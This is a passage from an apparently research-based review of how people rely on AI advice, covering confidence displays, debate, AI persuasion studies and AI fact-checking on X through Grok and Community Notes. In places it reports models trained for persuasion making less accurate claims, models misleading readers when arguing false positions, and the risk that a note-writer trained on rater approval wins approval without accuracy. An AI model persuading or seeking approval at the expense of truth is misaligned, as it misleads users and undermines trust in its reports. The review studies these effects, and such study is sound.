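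If a deliberately poor adviser helps nearly as much as a good one, the quality of the adviser's method can't be the main reason for the improvement. Both advisers may have supplied relevant facts, or a number in a plausible range that kept people from making very large errors. Either would help a layperson with an unfamiliar subject. There were only six questions, so it is hard to tell how well the result would generalize to others.

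The control group's weaker model could also have made that group's forecasts better or worse, so the trial compares two kinds of assistance rather than assistance with none. It also does not show that people improved on the assistant's own forecasts, because its main comparison is between groups of people. By the summer of 2026, the best specialised systems forecast almost as well as professional teams. An ordinary forecaster would probably gain more from such a system than from the 2024 assistant, but would find its forecasts harder to improve on.

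### Pooling answers by formula

In all these experiments the user gave the final answer. An alternative is to collect the person's answer and the model's separately and combine them by a fixed rule. Nikolas Zöller and colleagues took this approach in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), combining 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that doctors had given for 2,133 written cases with lists from five language models. The combined lists were more accurate than those of single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models, which meets a demanding standard for synergy.

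For example, under a simplified rule, each source ranks its diagnoses, and a diagnosis gets one point for each first place and half a point for each second place.

| Source | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Heart failure | Blood clot in the lung |
| Doctor 1 | Pneumonia | Blood clot in the lung |
| Doctor 2 | Blood clot in the lung | Pneumonia |

The blood clot gets 2 points, pneumonia 1.5 and heart failure 1. If the clot is the right diagnosis, the rule gives the correct answer even though the model and one doctor ranked another diagnosis first. It works because the sources made different mistakes but all listed the right diagnosis. Zöller and colleagues likewise attribute their result to doctors and models making different kinds of errors.

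If the doctors had seen the model's list first, some might have moved heart failure to the top, and the rule would have counted the model's mistake more than once. Pooling prevents this because each source answers independently. Pooling also prevents a person from discarding a right answer on a whim. Berger and colleagues write that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically, but that results are mixed when people see the AI's output and decide for themselves.

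Pooling requires suitable weights and errors that don't coincide. It also takes more work than asking a chatbot, because someone has to collect independent answers, match different names for the same thing and test the pooling rule on past cases. Zöller and colleagues could do this because they had thousands of cases with known diagnoses. Written cases also leave out the work of examining a patient and deciding which facts to record, as in the Oxford trial.

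### Conditions that separate gains from losses

The break-even calculation works for any study that reports unaided accuracy and accuracy with right and wrong advice. If unaided accuracy is u, and r1 and r0 are users' accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong, assistance helps once the model's accuracy exceeds

(u − r0) / (r1 − r0),

and the model does better than its users once its accuracy exceeds

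r0 / (1 − r1 + r0).

The last two rows of the table apply these formulas to the two clinical studies from Campagner and colleagues.

| Users | Unaided accuracy | Assistance helps above | Model does better than its users above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle solvers, first experiment | 46% | 36% | 52% |
| Puzzle solvers with money and feedback | 64% | 53% | 71% |
| Clinicians reading heart tracings | 59% | 56% | 63% |
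| Clinicians grading colitis | 83% | 74% | 86% |

In each row, the range between the thresholds contains the users' own accuracy, so synergy is possible only when the model and the user are about equally accurate. The colitis system, at 80%, was inside its range and produced synergy, while the heart system, at 70%, was above its range and produced only augmentation. This agrees with the meta-analyses, in which augmentation was larger when the AI outperformed people.

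The width of the range depends on how users choose which answers to accept. Suppose someone follows the model on a random half of the questions and answers the rest alone. Her accuracy is then the average of the model's accuracy and her own unaided accuracy, which can't exceed the higher of the two. Both thresholds equal her unaided accuracy, so there is no range. A range exists only if she follows right answers more often than wrong ones, or if she knows more about the questions the model gets wrong. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the model's errors were assigned at random, so participants didn't know more about the questions it got wrong, and their range reflects how selectively they used the chat. The colitis clinicians did know more about the questions on which the model failed.

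If a user's model is far above the range, trying to catch its errors will probably lower her accuracy unless she has specific evidence against an answer. She can gain more by consulting the model on every question and giving it all the relevant facts, the two steps at which the puzzle solvers and the Oxford participants lost most. If her accuracy is close to the model's, it makes sense to write down her own answer before looking at the model's, so that she or a formula can combine her independent judgement with the model's.

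A user can't tell from a model's general reputation how its reliability compares with her own, because the comparison can change from one question to the next. For example, leading models that were often right about the other films all failed on the question about the vehicle in the Italian comedy.

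## Experiments on how people respond to a model's stated confidence

A confidence figure on each answer could show users which questions a model is likely to get wrong, something they can't learn from its general reputation. The figure helps only if it reaches users and changes what they do. In experiments, stated confidence readily changes how much people believe a model but seldom makes their final answers more accurate.

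### What a model's probabilities implied and what readers believed

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects. A small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. For multiple choice, the model's confidence was the token probability of the letter it chose. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true".

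In the first experiment, 122 people each read the models' ordinary explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the models' probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for the people's estimates and for the models' probabilities, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
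| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities were quite informative about which answers were right, but readers picked up very little of that information. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' expected calibration error was about 0.29, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the rest.

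Some of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked them so that low and high model confidence were about equally common, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader who knew roughly how well GPT-3.5 does on ordinary exam questions would have expected too much of it here. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

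### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the replies. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while its shortest replies gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words. Readers' confidence rose with each step in stated certainty, for all three models. It also rose with each step in length, although the extra text didn't help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones (their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

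The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's confidence, so the same answer was worded as "sure" for some readers and "not sure" for others. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues afterwards kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Among these, readers' calibration error was much smaller, though generally still larger than the model's. Their discrimination also improved, with very strong evidence for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and moderate evidence for PaLM 2.

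A press summary from UC Irvine (2025) describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence, but no participant used a model that worked that way. The improvement also follows almost automatically from the other results. If wording moves readers' confidence, and internal confidence predicts accuracy, then selecting the cases where wording and internal confidence match must bring readers closer to the truth. If a model's wording consistently matched its confidence, people who used it for weeks might learn to rely on that wording more than these readers, who had no reason to.

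Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They got 51% right with GPT-3.5, while the model got 52%, and 45% right with PaLM 2, while the model got 47%. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Matched wording didn't raise their accuracy.

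We should expect this of people who know little about the subject. Suppose a calibrated model gives 40% to answer A and 20% to each of the other three. A is probably wrong, but someone with no other information should still choose it, because each of the other answers is less likely.

A model's stated confidence is more useful when a user can do something other than guess again. Suppose the model gives 100 answers, half with 40% confidence and half with 80%, and she has time to look up 50 of them. If she looks up the 40% half, she ends with 50 + 40 = 90 right answers. If she picks 50 at random, she ends with 50 + 30 = 80.

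### Scores, reasoning steps and highlighted words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before they decided. One group saw no confidence display, and a second saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage on each, and a fourth saw the answer with improbable words shaded red.

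| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One percentage | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Percentage per argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays reduced over-reliance. Shading made people agree with the model significantly more often overall (73% of the time, compared with 67%) without making them more selective. Perhaps an answer with little shading looks as if somebody has checked it, although token probabilities measure how predictable the words are. The single percentage seems to have increased under-reliance, but with 48 people in each group, both that increase and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

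The single percentage did help people choose which answers to check. People who saw it reported searching the internet on 51% of the questions the model got wrong and 40% of those it got right, a difference that was absent without a display. The argument diagram made people check less. Those who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions instead of 56% and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking, even though it came from the model itself.

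Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's usual overconfidence in the scores, so their experiment fairly tests what companies could display today but is a poor guide to what well-calibrated scores could achieve.

### Percentages, labels and hedges

The format of a confidence statement seems to matter less than one might expect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or a drug dose. Some saw a label of high or low confidence, and others saw "85%" or "30%", a more prominent bubble, or a sentence about how far sources agreed.

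On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62, so even the low-confidence answers stayed on the "accurate" side of the scale. The difference in ratings between correct and incorrect answers was almost exactly the same size. The effect of stated confidence didn't clearly depend on its format, though people initially trusted percentages slightly less than labels. Participants made no decisions, so the experiment measures impressions and can't show whether over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy changed.

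Interviews with eight AI users suggest why the numbers had so little effect. Users variously took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely it followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. A person who reads "85%" that way will check less than one who reads it as a 15% chance of error, so even a calibrated number can mislead. In a survey of 1,000 users, asking for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of verifying an answer.

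First-person hedges have the best results, though these come from an older experiment, published by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in 2024. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect. The first-person hedge also raised final accuracy, so people must have avoided more errors than they introduced by rejecting right answers.

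A hedge can do this only if models attach it to the doubtful answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites findings that models answering in English were less accurate when they used expressions of certainty. Readers who took such wording at face value would put more trust in the less accurate answers. Training models to state their confidence honestly could fix this, but so far the improvement carries over only partly to new kinds of questions.

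### Warnings, hints and abstention

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested simpler measures on 400 people. Each participant answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then read randomly good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer urging them to verify the advice, some saw uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance without a direct answer.

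These measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and only on the reasoning questions. This is surprising, because the disclaimer was identical on every answer and couldn't show which ones were wrong. There were only two reasoning questions, so the result may not generalise. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and people liked it less than plain advice. Guidance without an answer helped people keep their own judgement in both tasks, but they took significantly longer.

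Whether making users more cautious in general improves their accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a warning lowers users' accuracy by 5 percentage points when the model is right and raises it by 5 points when the model is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises only if the model is wrong more than half the time. If the model is right on 80% of questions, the warning lowers overall accuracy by 3 points.

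A model that abstains leaves the user to answer alone, which is a bigger step than hinting. None of these experiments tested abstention directly, but the earlier break-even figures indicate when it should help. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers gained from advice that was right more than 36% of the time. If they respond to every answer in the same way, a calibrated model should abstain for them only when its confidence is below 36%. For the film questions, the cutoff is about 15% if the aim is to get more answers right, and about 39% if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good. A single cutoff set by the developer can't suit all of these users.

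The figures assume that people working alone do as well on questions that are hard for the model as on other questions, which is optimistic. They also assume that the model's abstaining doesn't influence users. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment with news headlines, people believed false headlines more when ChatGPT gave an unsure answer about them, so an "I don't know" may well affect what users believe.

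### The user's own confidence

To decide whether to accept a model's answer, people also need to know how reliable they are themselves. In Villavicencio's experiment, participants rated their confidence in their own final answers at 4.21 out of 5 and their confidence in the model's at 3.41, although they got only about two-thirds of the questions right with web access. People who overrate themselves will reject good advice even when the model states its confidence accurately.

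*Are You Really Sure?* (2024), an older set of three studies, tried to correct this directly. It compared three ways of calibrating people's self-confidence, then tested how this affected decisions made with an AI. Calibrated participants performed better with the AI than uncalibrated ones, and relied on it more rationally in some respects but not all.

Displaying a model's confidence can also change people's confidence in their own judgments. Villavicencio's participants were less sure of their own answers when they saw a single percentage or the argument diagram, though they were no less accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI displayed high certainty, by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Bo and colleagues found that, in some conditions, people's confidence rose more after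 they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected advice than after they had chosen well.

Requiring people to answer before they see the model's answer is a common remedy for over-reliance. Bo's experiment can't show whether it works, because everyone answered first. The best-known test, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, is from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Participants had to answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with immediately showing the suggestion and an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

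Answering before seeing the model's advice may also make people cling to their answers. The clinicians in Campagner's two studies, who all answered first, mostly kept their right answers when the system was wrong, but gave up their wrong ones less than half the time when it was right. Neither study had a group that saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell how much of this reluctance to switch came from answering first. If much of it did, answering first would suit people who are about as accurate as the model and harm those who are far less accurate.

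Feedback has a stronger effect than any display of confidence. Money and feedback together doubled the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers. In Warren's experiment, the small differences in trust between the displays disappeared once people learned whether the chatbot had been right. Trust rose by 0.45 on the five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell somewhat further if the chatbot had claimed high confidence in the wrong answer.

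Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious confidence statements may be preferable because users punish confident errors heavily. But deliberately understating confidence would worsen calibration and encourage people to reject right answers. Users may also be overreacting to these errors. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and a user who abandons it after the first such error loses a reliable source.

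### Explanations and two-sided debate

Readers can learn from a confidence number that an answer is doubtful, but they need an argument to see where the mistake is. In practice, explanations often raise trust in right and wrong answers alike, as the long explanations in Steyvers's experiment did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty and no explanation. People's confidence in their decisions and their reported reliance on the AI did not differ significantly across the three conditions.

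Explanations are more useful when readers can check them against something outside the model. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which links to sources made people more confident in their answers. Those who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the AI, though some over-reliance remained.

Debate gives each side a reason to look for the other's mistakes. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. Two language models that could read the story argued for different answers, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the text. People answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

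The result is encouraging but depends on favourable conditions. One of the two answers was always right, the evidence was all in one text, and neither side could invent a quotation without the judge noticing. A person who asks a chatbot about a rumour usually hears one side and has no program to check the evidence.

### Persuasion without accuracy

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how effective one-sided argument can be. In their first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than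 a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI models' advantage came with longer replies, which averaged 294 words compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. These limits cut checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

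Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. An automated fact-checker rated the claims, and its mistakes could explain part of that difference by weakening the relationship with accurate claims. But participants' own ratings also suggest that accuracy made little difference to how they responded. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of 0.05 with how much participants felt the other party had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with feeling that they had learned a lot.

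A policy proposal has no right answer, so the people who changed their minds didn't necessarily become less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others made far less accurate ones. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But the experiments do show that readers could hardly tell good evidence from bad, so how convinced they were was a poor guide to the quality of what they had read.

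Making a model more persuasive can also make it less accurate. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and others, 2025), found that 81% of the models' claims were accurate. Training that favoured persuasive replies made chat models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training on examples raised that share by 4.9 points but had no significant effect on persuasion. Newer models weren't reliably more accurate. GPT-3.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of GPT-4.5, which came out more than two years later.

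*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models assigned to argue for a false position made more false and misleading statements, while those assigned a true one more often used mathematics and general principles. An attentive reader might learn to look for these differences. But other experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite have used conversations with AI to talk people both out of conspiracy theories and into them. Unlike in Khan's debates, where the second model challenged false claims, no opponent did so in any of these conversations.

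## Fact-checking by models on a live platform

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the questions, while on X (formerly Twitter), users choose which claims to check and models answer in public. A user can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. A model can also draft a note to go beneath the post, but the platform shows the note only if enough human raters find it helpful.

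### Asking Grok or Perplexity

Two chatbots answer fact-checking requests on X: Grok, the platform's own, and Perplexity, a search-based assistant from another company. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. According to the news outlet Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

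When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false. At least one bot must be wrong whenever they disagree, so disagreement on 47.4% of posts means their error rates average at least 23.7%. Posts that people put to both bots may be unusually contentious, so this figure may not apply to all requests.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did so 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. The PolitiFact study had no figure for agreement between professionals. By the same reasoning as for the bots, 64.0% agreement means the fact-checkers' error rates must average at least 18%, so even a perfect model would match them on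 at most 82% of posts.

The bots' shortfall was statistically significant in that sample, but the true gap may be smaller. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a September 2026 version of the study with 188 posts. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3%.

Versions of Grok that the researchers queried through the developer API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and about as often as fact-checkers agreed with each other. OpenAI had complained about Full Fact's use of an API, but here the API made the model look better. One possible reason is that the public bot answers within about a minute, perhaps before any reporter has looked into the claim, while a researcher's later query can find what reporters have since written. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran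 war* (2025) describes a fast-moving event of the kind where timing matters, in which AI-generated footage of fake strikes circulated alongside recycled pictures of earlier wars.

Renault and colleagues tested how the answers affect readers in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a model's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. DeVerna and colleagues had found worse results with an older model in their experiment on headlines. When participants in the Renault study knew which model had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's.

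People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. Political association is a poor basis for deciding when to defer to a source, because someone who trusts a brand accepts its wrong answers along with its right ones.

### What users ask about and what they get

Wack and Warren examined a 10% random sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". They used the language model Claude to classify Grok's replies. Among 24,439 posts with an answer, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0%, and declined to judge 2.1%.

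If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, people doubt true posts about as often as false ones. NewsGuard's audit of false claims therefore covered only about half of what users need from a chatbot. The verdicts could be wrong, but in a check on 600 requests, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding posts Perplexity couldn't resolve. This suggests Grok isn't simply agreeing or disagreeing with everything, though both models may have relied on the same mistaken sources.

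Grok seldom abstains, and it gives readers little evidence they can check. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Users must therefore usually search for the evidence themselves or trust Grok without it.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes works more slowly. Volunteer contributors write short notes with sources on posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple average of these ratings would let the political side with more raters decide the result.

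The platform instead uses a method called matrix factorisation, which De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. In simplified form, it looks for the numbers that make the following formula fit all past ratings as closely as possible:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

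The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without data on how they vote in elections. In practice, these estimates closely track political leaning. A note's helpfulness score is the part of its ratings that raters' generosity and viewpoints don't explain. It roughly measures how a rater in the political middle would judge the note.

Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate a note, and 90% of the first group but only 20% of the second find it helpful. Overall, 83% of raters find it helpful, but the average of the two groups' percentages is 55%. Another note is rated helpful by 70% of each group, so both figures are 70%. The algorithm scores the second note higher, although a smaller share of its raters found it helpful.

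The algorithm also pulls every note's score towards zero, and only a large number of ratings can overcome the pull. Suppose the pull has the weight of ten ratings, and two notes would each score 0.50 without it. A note with 22 ratings then scores 0.50 × 22/32, or 0.34, and one with 51 ratings scores 0.50 × 51/61, or 0.42. If the threshold for showing a note is 0.40, readers see only the second.

### A field test of model-written notes

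Since September 2025, X has allowed outside developers to run models that propose notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built a system to do this and ran it for three months from November 2025. It used Grok to search the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to assess whether a note was worthwhile and, if so, write it. The system wrote nothing for 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 6.9% because it lacked evidence.

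The model published 1,614 notes, each labelled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. Among raters in the political centre, human notes had an average rating of about 0.785, and the model's notes averaged about 0.10 higher.

The advantage was about as large among left-leaning raters, but only about one point among right-leaning ones. On Li and Bakker's fitted curve, raters far to the right preferred the human notes. The result is also more modest among people who rated both a model's note and a human's note on the same post. They gave both notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the model's 15.8% of the time and the human's 13.2%.

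Even so, X showed only 13.07% of the model's notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. People could write a note whenever they noticed a post, but the model had to wait until enough users had flagged the post. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the model's. The model's notes had a median of 22 ratings and the human notes had 51. Fewer ratings lower a note's score.

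To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18). By these scores, 2.40% of the model's notes and 1.89% of the human notes would have qualified for display, but that difference could be due to chance. Timing could therefore plausibly explain the lower rate, but the test doesn't show that model notes would appear more often than human ones if both started at the same time. It also didn't randomly assign posts to people and models. The model wrote only on posts that users had flagged and that it judged worth a note.

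Raters could also tick reasons for their ratings. They credited the model's notes with good sources more often than the human notes (58.2% against 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%). But they were more likely to say that a model's note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Among ratings that were not fully favourable, raters called the model's notes incorrect about as often as the human ones (24.0% against 22.6%). The model's advantage seems to lie in sourcing and tone, and there is no sign that raters found its notes more accurate.

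### The platform's own writer

The largest source of model-written notes is now the Community Writer, which the platform runs itself. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which built the writer. They have released its code, and the notes and ratings are public, so outsiders can check many of the paper's counts.

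In June 2026 the writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes shown on X, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. In December 2025, all AI writers together produced about 11% of shown notes, according to Indicator.

The writer submits notes on very few of the posts it considers. The table tracks posts from the platform's largest feed. A post can enter this feed after a single sign of doubt from a user, such as a question to Grok.

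| Stage | Posts in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Judged likely enough to get a helpful note | 116,649 |
| Writer drafts a note | 76,787 |
| Draft passes further automatic checks and goes to raters | 8,981 |
| Raters find a note helpful and X shows it | 946 |

Automatic checks continue after a note is submitted. One model processes ratings as they arrive and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. These deletions partly explain how the writer gets so many notes shown with so few ratings. Deleting notes early saves volunteers time, but it can also remove an accurate note whose first raters happened to be unsympathetic.

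Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written notes. They interpret this as a sign that contributors saw no need for an alternative, but it could equally mean that no contributor had time to write one. The number of notes shown per day grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, but we don't know how it would have changed without AI writers.

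Models may also be displacing the volunteers. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used contributors' activity in the three months before Grok began answering questions on X to project their later activity. In the three months afterwards, requests for notes, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. A projection based on three months of data is weak evidence that Grok caused the decline, but any such decline would matter for AI notes too, since they depend on volunteers to rate them.

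### Notes drafted by Grok and revised with contributors

In February 2026, X began testing notes that people and a model write together. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to revise it. De and colleagues analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May, covering 10,600 posts.

With feedback, both the final and the best version of a note tended to score higher than Grok's first draft. But only 1.8% of these notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone.

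That doesn't mean joint writing makes notes worse. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it, according to Miller and colleagues, and the median joint note had only five raters across all its versions. Only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The posts also differed, since 76.5% of those with joint notes had no other kind of note. Joint notes may go to posts that few people see or that are hard to check.

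The people who took part were unusually active and politically polarised. When Grok adopted a suggestion that challenged its main claim, the note's score rose by about 0.085 more than when it adopted other suggestions. Including verifiable evidence in a suggestion made no clear difference, but the analysis covers only 285 revisions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The agreement protocols described earlier guaranteed better estimates only if both parties learned the truth after each case. On X, Grok and the contributors learn only whether other people liked the note.

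### Helpfulness and truth

A helpfulness score measures approval across political divides. Such approval probably correlates with truth to some extent, because a false note that embarrasses one side gives that side a reason to look for the error. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the COVID-19 and vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. But the study covered one subject with a large body of authoritative research, and X didn't yet have AI note writers.

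A model trained to win approval may learn to do so in ways that have little to do with accuracy. The Community Writer includes a version of Grok trained on what raters have found helpful, and another model that predicts how they will rate each draft. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, training chat models to be persuasive made their claims slightly less accurate. Nobody has shown that the same is happening with notes. To find out, fact-checkers could judge the accuracy of a random sample of notes from each range of helpfulness scores, without knowing who wrote them. The results would also show how likely a note with a given score is to be true, which the score doesn't measure.

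Raters who disagree about politics can still share a mistake. Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning raters would each approve a certain kind of false note 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both groups approve it 4% of the time. If both rely on the same misleading article, both approve it 20% of the time, and requiring agreement adds no protection. Models can also cause shared errors. Li and Bakker found that 2.6% of human-written notes cited Grok, so some of the human judgement in the system already comes from a model.

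In Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, the developer of a note-writing model for the 2026 American elections warns that raters may never approve a correction, even if it is accurate and neutrally worded. The evidence may also be hard to find. Voting deadlines are on official websites, but to check a new video of a ballot worker doing something odd, someone has to find out where and when it happened.

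NewsGuard found 189 posts on X that repeated false claims about the US midterms, and only 13 of them had a note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). The share was similar in Wack and Warren's data, where 7.0% of the posts that Grok called false had a visible note. Some of the notes may be missing because there were too few raters rather than because of partisan disagreement, but a reader can't tell the cause in a given case.

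### A direct answer or a filtered note

Both designs can use the same model. Grok's answer goes straight to the reader, who must decide whether to defer to it, whereas many people judge a model-written Community Note before the public sees it. The table uses Wack and Warren's figures for posts that somebody had asked Grok about.

| | Grok's replies | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the public sees | The model | Human raters |
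| Typical delay after a user's question | 59 seconds | 7.3 hours, if X shows a note |
| Coverage | Nearly every question for which the researchers recovered an answer got a substantive verdict | X showed a note on 3.3% of posts |
| Can confirm that a post is true | Yes | No |

The last row reflects X's policy of not showing notes that say a post is not misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and raters marked them as helpful more often than notes that flagged a problem.

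Which design makes readers more accurate depends on how good the model is. Suppose readers behave like the users in the first worked example, who were right 60% of the time alone. With the model, they were right 90% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Suppose also that raters approve 20% of the model's right answers and 4% of its wrong ones, and that readers who see no note do as well as they would alone.

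| Model's accuracy | Readers alone | Model answers every question | Only approved notes appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 76% | 64% |
| 50% | 60% | 55% | 62% |

Direct answers from the better model help readers far more than approved notes do, because raters hold back most of the model's right answers along with its wrong ones. With the worse model, direct answers make readers less accurate than they would be on their own, while approved notes still help a little. Filtering by raters therefore makes most sense when the model is unreliable or its reliability is unknown. The rates in this example are invented, since nobody has measured how often Community Notes raters approve a model's true and false notes.

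The example counts a single reader for each post, but Wack and Warren point out that Grok's replies often reach only small audiences, whereas everyone who sees the post can see an approved note. A note can also influence people before it is approved. The journalism magazine CJR describes how a false note about footage of a protest spread as a screenshot before raters had finished judging it, and led to accusations of manipulation against the broadcaster MSNBC.

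Readers may also do worse than before when they see no note. Wack and Warren cite a 2020 experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings. A reader on X who likewise takes a missing note as a sign that a post is true will often be wrong, because most of the false posts in NewsGuard's sample had no note.
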